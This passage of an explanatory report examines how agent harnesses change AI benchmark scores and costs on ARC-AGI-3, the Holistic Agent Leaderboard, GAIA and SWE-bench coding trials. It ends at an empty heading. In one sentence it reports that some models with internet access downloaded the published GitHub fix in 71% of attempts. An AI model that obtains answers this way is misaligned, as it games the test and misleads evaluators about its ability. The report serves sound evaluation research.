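A harness can give a model much more than its developer's standard memory features. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) added parts to the official harness one at a time and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games after each addition.

| Harness, each row adding to the one before | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with boards as text | 13.3% |
| Boards as images | 47.3% |
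| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two note files, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1% |
| A store of every past image, which the model can search and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0% |

The gains of 34 points from images and 24 from the image store depend on what else is in the harness. Images helped the bare harness enormously, but when Han and colleagues switched the finished harness back to text, the score hardly changed. One likely reason is that images take up less space. A board takes about 4,000 tokens as text and 308 as an image, so a harness with limited room can keep far more of the game in view as images. This matters less once the model can look up any earlier board, although the text version still used more than twice as many tokens.

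The main weakness of compaction is that a summary may omit a detail the agent later needs. VISTA's image store avoids this by keeping every image, including the frames of short animations, so the model can choose later which ones to retrieve. In one game, after the board reset, Sol retrieved four images from the previous 22 turns and used them to reconstruct the map.

These scores make it possible to split Sol's full improvement into the two parts defined earlier, with 13.3% for the test harness, 38.3% for the settings in OpenAI's products and 99.0% for the new harness:

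99.0 − 13.3 = (38.3 − 13.3) + (99.0 − 38.3)

That is 25.0 points of handicap and 60.7 points of headroom. The headroom is an upper estimate, because the best product on sale may already have done better than 38.3%. OpenAI changed only two settings in its test, whereas Codex can also run code.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on these games in ordinary coding agents, which could write and run programs, with and without a log. The log was a text file in which the harness recorded every move, the plan behind it and the resulting board. It could exceed 320,000 lines, far too many for a context window, so the agent had to search it with code. On the public games, with a limit of 500 moves, the log raised scores by an average of 18.0 percentage points. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

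The log helped little without good tools for searching it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search for patterns and 38.3% when it could run Python. Letting it write and edit files, which is how agents usually keep notes, added the last 2.9 points. Fox and colleagues could cut the model's working context to about a quarter of its usual length without lowering the score when it had the log, but the same cut lowered the score when it didn't.

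The gains also varied between games in a way that supports the memory explanation. The log made little difference when the current board showed nearly everything the agent needed, but in a maze where one set of controls moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 34.2% without the log and 100% in all five runs with it. Luck played a large part in other results. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but taking its best run on each game gives 60.1%, so small differences between single runs in this range are not very reliable.

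The foundation also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, with an isolated environment for running code. Astra wrote its own software for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a route. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program called maze_solver.py. It added combat_solver.py when it encountered combat rules and patrol_solver.py when the guards started to move, and it used sync_state.py to compare its predictions with what happened.

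Such programs are especially valuable because the scoring system doesn't count simulated moves. An agent with an accurate copy of the game can try thousands of routes and then play only the best one. The foundation points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and that these results reflect the model and its tools together.

### Claude Opus 5 and Nvidia's AVO

The most quoted example of a harness effect on these games involves a different model, Claude Opus 5. In July 2026 it set a record with an official score of 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score only for high reasoning effort, because the testers had little time. Four weeks later NVIDIA (2026) announced that its own agent system had scored 100% with Opus 5.

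The system, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), is a general coding agent that Nvidia first used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. In one such job it worked for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a program. Two parts are meant to keep it working that long. A persistent memory stores earlier attempts, test results and reasoning, so the agent can carry on when its context window fills up. A supervisor watches for signs that the main agent is stuck or repeating itself, and can direct it to a different strategy.

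For the games, Nvidia's engineers kept this agent and replaced the tools that connected it to its task. They borrowed several ideas from an early version of VISTA but gave the model each board as exact text, without images. The agent received a list of the available actions but no description of the rules or the goal. It finished all 183 public levels in 6,624 moves, about 9% fewer than the 7,302 that Han and colleagues report for Opus 5 in VISTA.

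The official score of 30.2% comes from the semi-private games and AVO's 100% from the public ones, so the 70-point difference between them is not due to AVO alone. Han and colleagues calculated from the foundation's published results that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in the official harness, which reduces the difference to 59.3 points. Some of the remaining difference may be due to reasoning effort, which also differed between the two tests. NVIDIA itself warns against treating the two figures as a direct measurement of AVO's contribution, and says that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the memory system.

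There is no standard way to adjust scores for the difference between the public and semi-private games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper describes the public set as easier for both people and AI, but in its current testing policy the foundation expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. In the official harness, Sol and Opus 5 scored 5.5 and 10.5 points higher on the public games.

Another weakness of the public games is that anyone building a harness can study them first, whichever model it runs. The foundation showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying human moves. Opus 5 and Sol also came out after the public games, so Han and colleagues could not rule out that the games were in the training data.

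The case for a real effect is still strong, because very different harnesses have given similar results. Opus 5 reached 100% in both VISTA and AVO. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a third harness, based on PRO-LONG's log, in which Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Other developers have used the games to test software that improves harnesses automatically. Astra's 99.9% comes from the semi-private set, so it is better evidence that memory also helps on games the harness builders haven't seen.

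### What counts as a fair test

The foundation wants to know how close models are to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its staff argue that a system with this ability shouldn't need outside help designed for each new task. If a harness contains advice about the games, the score partly reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

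An early experiment gave the foundation some support for this view. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness from Duke University and 0.0% without it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones. That now looks too pessimistic, because stronger models have since completed all 25 public games with the same general-purpose harnesses. But part of that improvement came from the models, and the concern about harnesses tailored to a test still applies.

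A minimal common interface also makes models easier to compare. Every model gets the same information and has to choose what to write down, so a higher score can't be due to a developer's better memory system.

OpenAI replies that a test always measures the harness along with the model, even when the harness is minimal. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, with that reasoning still available on the next turn. A harness that removes it applies the same rules to every model, but it hurts a model that relies on private reasoning more than one that usually writes everything in its visible answer. OpenAI therefore recommends testing models with the settings that real products use. It has an obvious interest in recommending those settings because they give its models higher scores, but that doesn't make its description of the harness wrong.

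The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, responded that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" remain off limits, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable. He said that using different settings for different developers could create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now recognises both harnesses and says it labels their results separately.

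The Standard harness shows how models compare when each must manage its memory through its own notes. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model plays using the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would experience. Neither score is an upper limit on what the model can do. Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 99.0% in VISTA, so anyone who took the first figure as Sol's maximum would have badly underestimated it, even though the test matched the product.

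### Comparisons across harnesses

Confusion began after Astra's launch, when many reports compared its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement, but of 55 points rather than 92. Some reporters got it right from the start, including Buntz (2026), whose *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* gave both of Astra's scores and explained the difference the day after the foundation listed the result.

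Another comparison across different sets of games may have reversed the ranking of two models. In July, The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score was from the public games and Opus 5's was from the semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 had scored 40.7% in the official harness, slightly higher than Sol even with OpenAI's settings.

The Nvidia result was reported in a similar way. 24matins' *Nvidia change la donne avec son harness pour agents IA* (2026) reported that Nvidia's harness had taken Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Nvidia warns against this reading well down its announcement, but the subtitle says that AVO "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%". Strands Agents likewise compares its 99.95% with the official 30.16% without mentioning that the games were different.

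ARC Prize's own summary table, *Results*, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not name the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, the Standard figure, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, the Provider Adapter figure. By late November 2026 the column also showed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Readers cannot tell from that column alone how much of the rise since July came from better models and how much from letting them keep their memory.

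## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: the same models under different harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 comparisons involve one kind of task and only a few models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is broader, and each of its scores belongs to a model running in a particular harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, and recorded the accuracy, tokens used and cost in dollars for each combination. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, now shows a total of 26,597 attempts at tasks, but the team has stopped adding new models while it studies reliability. The results discussed here come from models released in 2025.

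Kapoor and colleagues built a general harness with the same tools on every benchmark, including web search, a command line, a file editor and Python. On some benchmarks they compared it with harnesses other teams had designed for that kind of task. SWE-Agent, for example, gives a model commands for finding and editing code, while CORE-Agent has prompts about reproducing the results of scientific papers. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on software problems and in 9 of 12 on reproducing papers.

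### Fifty software problems

Some of the largest gaps are on SWE-bench Verified Mini, 50 problems chosen at random from a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. These figures come from the leaderboard page of the same name.

| Model | SWE-Agent | General harness | Cost: SWE-Agent | Cost: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | $506 | $128 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | $163 | $58 |
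| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | $259 | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high effort | 54% | 46% | $1,600 | $400 |

Each of the 50 problems is worth two percentage points. A score p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), which is 6.6 points for a score of 68%, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. If the two runs are independent, the interval for Sonnet 4.5's 34-point difference is about 16 to 52 points, and the interval for GPT-5's difference is about 17 to 51. The harness clearly made a difference for both models, but these runs give only a rough estimate of its size. Opus 4.1's eight-point difference could easily be due to chance.

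Most entries are single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. An exception is Opus 4.1 without the high-effort setting, which scored 54% and 68% in two SWE-Agent runs. The project's front page shows the 68%.

Most of these gaps are handicap, in the sense used earlier. SWE-Agent already existed, so the 34% score understated what programmers could get from Sonnet 4.5. Some very low scores probably also involve a fault or a mismatch between model and harness. OpenAI's o3 solved none of the 50 problems in the general harness, though the run cost $586. It is unlikely to have lacked the ability to solve any, because it solved 23 of them (46%) in SWE-Agent.

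The general harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the published costs exaggerate its advantage because they leave out the money SWE-Agent saves by reusing computation on repeated text.

### Changes in model rankings

A leaderboard's ranking of models can depend on its harness, because changing the harness doesn't always change every model's score by the same amount. Kapoor and colleagues tested ten model settings on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, using two browsing harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 came first in SeeAct, with 42.3% at a cost of $171, but sixth in Browser-Use, with 32.0% at a cost of $736. All the Claude models did better in Browser-Use, while most of OpenAI's did better in SeeAct.

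A specialised harness does not always produce the higher score, either. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, six of the nine model settings that ran in both harnesses scored higher in the general one than in the specialised research one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort scored 64.2% in the general harness and 35.8% in the specialised one. Claude Opus 4 scored higher in the specialised harness, with 57.6% compared with 30.3% in the general one.

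Gundlach and colleagues measured these changes with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so about 58% of pairs kept their order ((1 + 0.17)/2), little better than the 50% expected by chance. Rankings on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, were mostly the same in both harnesses.

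On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the best models in CORE-Agent were not the best in Claude Code. According to Princeton University, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent that the team declared the benchmark solved. The automatic score of 77.8% rose to 95.5% after people corrected grading errors, with no change to the model or the harness. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may do well because Anthropic can train Claude inside it, but they note that they cannot confirm this from the data.

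### Does the harness explain more than the model?

Gundlach and colleagues also used the leaderboard's results for 18 models to compare how much models and harnesses matter at a given price. They fitted a regression of this form:

logit(score) = benchmark effect + b × log(price) + (model effect or harness effect)

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With only the benchmark and the price, the regression had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so it explained about half the variation after a penalty for the number of terms. In separate regressions, adding an effect for each harness improved the fit more than adding an effect for each model.

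This result is easy to overstate because stronger models often cost more, so the price term may absorb some of the difference between models before the model effects enter the regression. Most harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, which makes a good harness hard to distinguish from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues account for this by including the benchmark effects from the start, so they attribute to a harness only what the benchmark does not explain.

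They also found cases where a specialised harness matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so this saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. The comparison uses the best results available in each harness at each price, and those results can come from different models.

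In Kapoor and colleagues' results on ScienceAgentBench, a data analysis benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12.8% for $0.19 in a specialised harness. The closest score in the general harness was 10.8%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost $41.22, more than 200 times as much. The difference in cost was smaller when the model stayed the same. At low effort, o4-mini scored 27.4% for $3.95 in the specialised harness and 19.6% for $77.32, about 20 times as much, in the general one.

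Nearly all of the analysis compares harnesses with the leaderboard's one general harness. The others would have looked much better against a baseline without tools, and worse against a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues found an extreme case in the harness supplied with TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, whose prompt included examples from the test. They discovered this only after spending $1,000 on runs, and discarded the results. The data also do not follow harnesses over time, so they cannot show whether harnesses are improving or how much room for improvement remains.

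Other evidence suggests that the harness matters little. According to a blog post, *scaffolding myth* (2026), the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variation in performance on IBM's Exgentic benchmark, and the harness only 0.6%. This account is second-hand, but some controlled trials of coding agents have also found small differences between harnesses. Findings of large and small effects are compatible, because the share of variation a harness explains depends on which harnesses and models researchers compare. Exgentic compared five general-purpose harnesses, including Claude Code. If all of them work reasonably well, switching between them would change performance little.

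In SWE-Agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24% on SWE-bench Verified Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort scored 72%, so the spread between models in that harness was at least 48 points. The largest gap between harnesses on this benchmark was also 48 points, although Zhang and colleagues describe the harness gaps as much larger than the spread between models in either harness.

### A pre-registered test on GAIA

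The leaderboard's harnesses came from different teams and differ in many ways at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison and published the hypotheses and design before collecting any data. Five models each attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in each of three harnesses. The set had 53 questions at the easier Level 1 and 86 at Level 2.

One harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and using tools. Another, planner-actor-rater, had the model divide up the task, carry it out and review the work in three separate roles. In the last, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then followed it from a fresh prompt.

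Starace predicted that changing the harness would move at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score moved by 23.

The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness held on Level 1 but failed on Level 2. After Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, the gaps between the best and worst harness on Level 1 were 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model had the largest gap.

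Starace also expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. On Level 2, planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct for the three Claude models, but the gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance.

The last prediction, that planner-then-executor would do especially well on questions with attached documents, also failed. Only one of ten comparisons supported it, and that result disappeared when Starace excluded the faulty attempts. The test was weak because it had only 16 document questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all the Level 2 ones correctly in ReAct, which left no room for improvement on those.

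The study's headline result, a 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, excludes attempts broken by a software fault. Anthropic's web-fetching tool sometimes returned an error code that the test software could not read, which ended the attempt. Opus completed only 82% of its Level 2 attempts in planner-actor-rater. With the broken attempts left out, Opus scored 84% there and 56% in ReAct. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The 28-point figure assumes that the broken attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. That may be too generous, because the fault occurred when the agent fetched web pages and could have affected harder questions more often.

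The tools also differed. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two harnesses had web search and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from both of those harnesses, so better tools could account for much of its improvement. Haiku's Level 1 results are better evidence that the structure of the loop matters, because it scored 22.6% in planner-then-executor, clearly less than in planner-actor-rater, which had the same tools.

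More elaborate harnesses did not always cost more to run. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Gemini in planner-then-executor had the highest Level 2 accuracy, 86%, and the lowest cost, $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet in planner-actor-rater cost $1.20 per correct answer.

### What should authors report?

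Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a "Harness Card". The table shows the information they ask for and some settings from the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

| Part | What authors disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits on time and steps | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | The available tools, their descriptions and error messages | Only tools relevant to the task |
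| Context | Window size, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, with older steps summarised |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries and stopping rule | Up to three attempts after a tool failure |
| Observability | The records that authors keep | Full logs and the last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work | A self-check at every step |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

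To compare models, authors would then either run every model in the same disclosed harness or test at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how much the scores and rankings change. Zhang and colleagues tried the second approach with three models and three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
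|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models. The ratio is this high partly because Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and harnesses ranging from bare to elaborate. They do not claim that it applies generally.

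They also compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine cases. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point difference, which is one solved attempt out of 200. Still, such a test can be affordable, as the whole grid cost $216 in model use.

One objection to the proposal is that better models will manage their own memory and recover from their own mistakes, so the harness will stop mattering. Zhang and colleagues reply that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code rather than removing them. Starace's Level 2 results also show no sign that the problem is disappearing. The objection has some force, though, because GPT-6 Astra's careful notes partly made up for its missing memory on ARC-AGI-3.

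Others would prefer that everyone use one standard harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but any standard harness will suit some models better than others. On Online Mind2Web, SeeAct would favour most of OpenAI's models and Browser-Use would favour Anthropic's.

A standard harness would be less of a problem if model rankings rarely changed with the harness. Starace cites a 2026 analysis by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which rankings stayed stable even though scores were hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues cite ranking reversals in their own results, but the leaderboard's results on GAIA and Online Mind2Web are stronger evidence that rankings can change.

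One could also argue that separating the model from the harness is artificial, because customers use them together. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* evaluates them together, and each row gives the success rate and cost of one agent paired with one model. Zhang and colleagues agree that the combination is what matters to a customer, but they object to presenting scores as rankings of models, because readers cannot interpret those scores without knowing the harness.

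Even with disclosure, a developer could try many harnesses, publish results from the one that most favours its own model, and describe that harness accurately on the card. Zhang and colleagues do not resolve this problem.

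## Controlled trials of coding agents: similar success, different cost

A controlled trial gives the same model the same tasks in two or more harnesses, so any difference in the results comes from the harness or from chance. Researchers ran several such trials on coding agents in 2026. In most of them, a model solved about as many problems in one popular harness as in another, even when one cost several times as much to run. The largest differences came from harnesses that ran out of space or had a faulty connection to the test, but a few trials also had large gaps between harnesses that all seemed to work.

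### Running the same harness twice

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as a baseline for comparing harnesses. They ran seven models (five in the study's first version) in three harnesses that programmers use, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the history. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, much longer instructions and automatic compaction of the history.

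The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A harness with a good web tool could have scored highest in such a trial even if its programming features did not help.

All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour each. The table shows how many tasks five of the models solved in each run.

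| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No harness was best for every model, and the harnesses' average success rates across all seven models were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning one harness, while switching models changed 26%.

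Results like these make it harder to interpret claims that each harness brings out different abilities. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder solved 79 of 100 tasks in at least one of six harnesses but only 5 in all six. Luck can produce a similar pattern. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task in each harness, it will solve the task in at least one of the six 98% of the time and in all six less than 2% of the time. Liu and Han looked for lasting differences by finding tasks that only one of two harnesses solved in each of two runs. Of these 12 tasks, 5 were solved by the same harness both times and 7 by a different harness each time.

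Four of the models also attempted 447 easier tasks. On these, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The interval excludes an average gap of even 2 points, which is stronger evidence of similar performance than failing to find a difference. The intervals for single models are wider, but eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses still excluded a gap of more than 5 points.

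Even with this many tasks, the result of a single run can be misleading. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

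When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose two harnesses disagree on 25% of tasks and one is truly 5 points better. Then the better harness alone solves 15% of the tasks, and the other alone solves 10%.

Let d be the share of tasks on which they disagree and δ the true difference. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately

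n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection (the power). With d = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, n is about 780 tasks. With that many tasks, the better harness would typically win 117 of the disagreements and lose 78.

| True difference | Tasks needed if harnesses disagree on 13% | Tasks needed if they disagree on 25% |
|---|---|---|
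| 2 points | 2,550 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 410 | 780 |
| 10 points | 100 | 190 |

If two harnesses get different results on 25% of the tasks in a 50-task trial, only 12 or 13 tasks help show which harness is better. With 12 such tasks, one harness has to succeed on at least 10 of them for a significant result, which means a lead of 16 percentage points. A true 5-point advantage would produce a significant result only about one time in ten. If the two harnesses tie, the 95% interval for the difference still runs from about −14 to +14 points.

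Such a trial can therefore rule out a gap as large as the 34 points between two harnesses running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but it cannot show that two harnesses are equally good. When the harnesses disagree on fewer tasks, the interval is narrower, but fewer tasks provide evidence about which harness is better. At 13% disagreement, the results differ on about six tasks, and the same harness has to succeed on all six for the trial to show a difference.

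*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so for MiniMax, Goose may be as good as the other two or much worse.

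Repeating each task helps average out luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't correct for a set of tasks that happens to suit one harness. A trial with ten runs of 50 tasks is therefore less informative about other work than one run of 500 tasks.

### Do developers' own harnesses have an advantage?

A company that makes both a model and a harness can tune each to the other. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 80 private tasks. Most came from three codebases belonging to Arjmandi's company, and 19 were programming contest problems published after the models' stated training cutoffs. The models are therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

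Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with many developers' models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Each combination ran twice. The 95% interval for the advantage of the developer's harness over deepagents was −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. Arjmandi designed the trial to detect differences of about 12 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

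The average for Opus may also hide two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on the 61 codebase tasks and 23.7 points better on the contest problems. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results. There were only 19 contest problems, and the 80 tasks were not a random sample, since 24 were included because the two developers' systems had different results on them in an earlier run. That the harness helps on one kind of task and hurts on the other is a good hypothesis for another trial.

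METR measures time horizons in its own general-purpose harnesses, and critics suspected that models would do much better in commercial products. In February 2026, a METR staff member compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals, and the harness then carries out the best one.

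To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

When a product did much worse than METR's harness on a task, the tester read the record of the attempt to check for broken software. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and the tester rescored them. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

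The handicap in METR's measurements of these two models was probably small. But people usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, and in this trial the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, though there was no user to reply. The trial also did not include GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might use Codex better. The tester doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, though even a doubling would be substantial.

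The result also depends on METR's harnesses being good. On SWE-bench Pro, the same Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in a standard test harness. So a commercial product can have a large advantage over one test harness and none over another.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later used a repaired version of that benchmark to test three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three harnesses, counting one attempt per task. The harness Pi, like OpenCode, adds file tools to a command line.

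| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7% and the differences between tasks about 32%. These shares are small partly because the models solved nearly every task. GLM-5.3 had at most 4.4 points left to gain in any harness, so the test could not have shown a large improvement, though it did show a large loss for Inkling in Pi.

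Software problems do not explain Inkling's loss. Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the test images until the researchers patched them. A software version mismatch later spoiled 13 attempts across the trial, but none of them were Inkling's attempts in Pi.

### What the extra money buys

Costs varied more than success rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, Liu and Han found that an attempt in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode. Over two runs, the model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

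Costs differ partly because the instructions and tool descriptions sent again at every step vary in length, from about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent to 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Claude Code also keeps the model's reasoning in the history.

A harness with a short prompt can still be expensive to run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per attempt in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. The history grew with every step, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

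Dan and colleagues also saw the harness's effect on token use vary by model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study of seven models, which also found that changing the harness moved success rates by a few points but multiplied the cost.

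The largest reported difference in token use is less reliable. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used a reported 28,142 tokens per solved task. It solved 48% of tasks, so that is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns. An agent that resends its instructions and history every turn would use far more, so Goose's counter probably leaves out much of the input. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

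Arjmandi discovered such an error after publishing a first version with the wrong costs. Providers charge less for cached text, which they have already processed in an earlier call. Some software includes cached text in its count of input tokens, and some reports it separately. Arjmandi's program added the cached text to the total in either case, so an input of 1,000 tokens that included 950 cached ones was counted as 1,950.

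After correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness when running Opus, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's when running GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio is uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record. If all the missing cost belonged to one harness, the ratio could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 2.3, depending on which harness it was.

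Cost also depends on the company that serves the model. In *Harbor-Index*, a benchmark that plots success against cost, open models were far more expensive in Claude Code than in the harness Terminus-2, because requests from Claude Code through the service OpenRouter seldom reused cached text. A customer with this setup would pay the higher price, but a different provider might remove much of the difference.

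In Arjmandi's trial, the harnesses also differed in how often Opus ran out of time. In deepagents, 32 of 160 attempts reached the 20-minute limit, compared with one in Anthropic's harness. Eleven of those 32 had already produced a correct fix when the software stopped them. A stricter rule that counted every unfinished attempt as a failure would have lowered deepagents' score by about 7 points and made Anthropic's harness look clearly better.

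### Harnesses that were missing something

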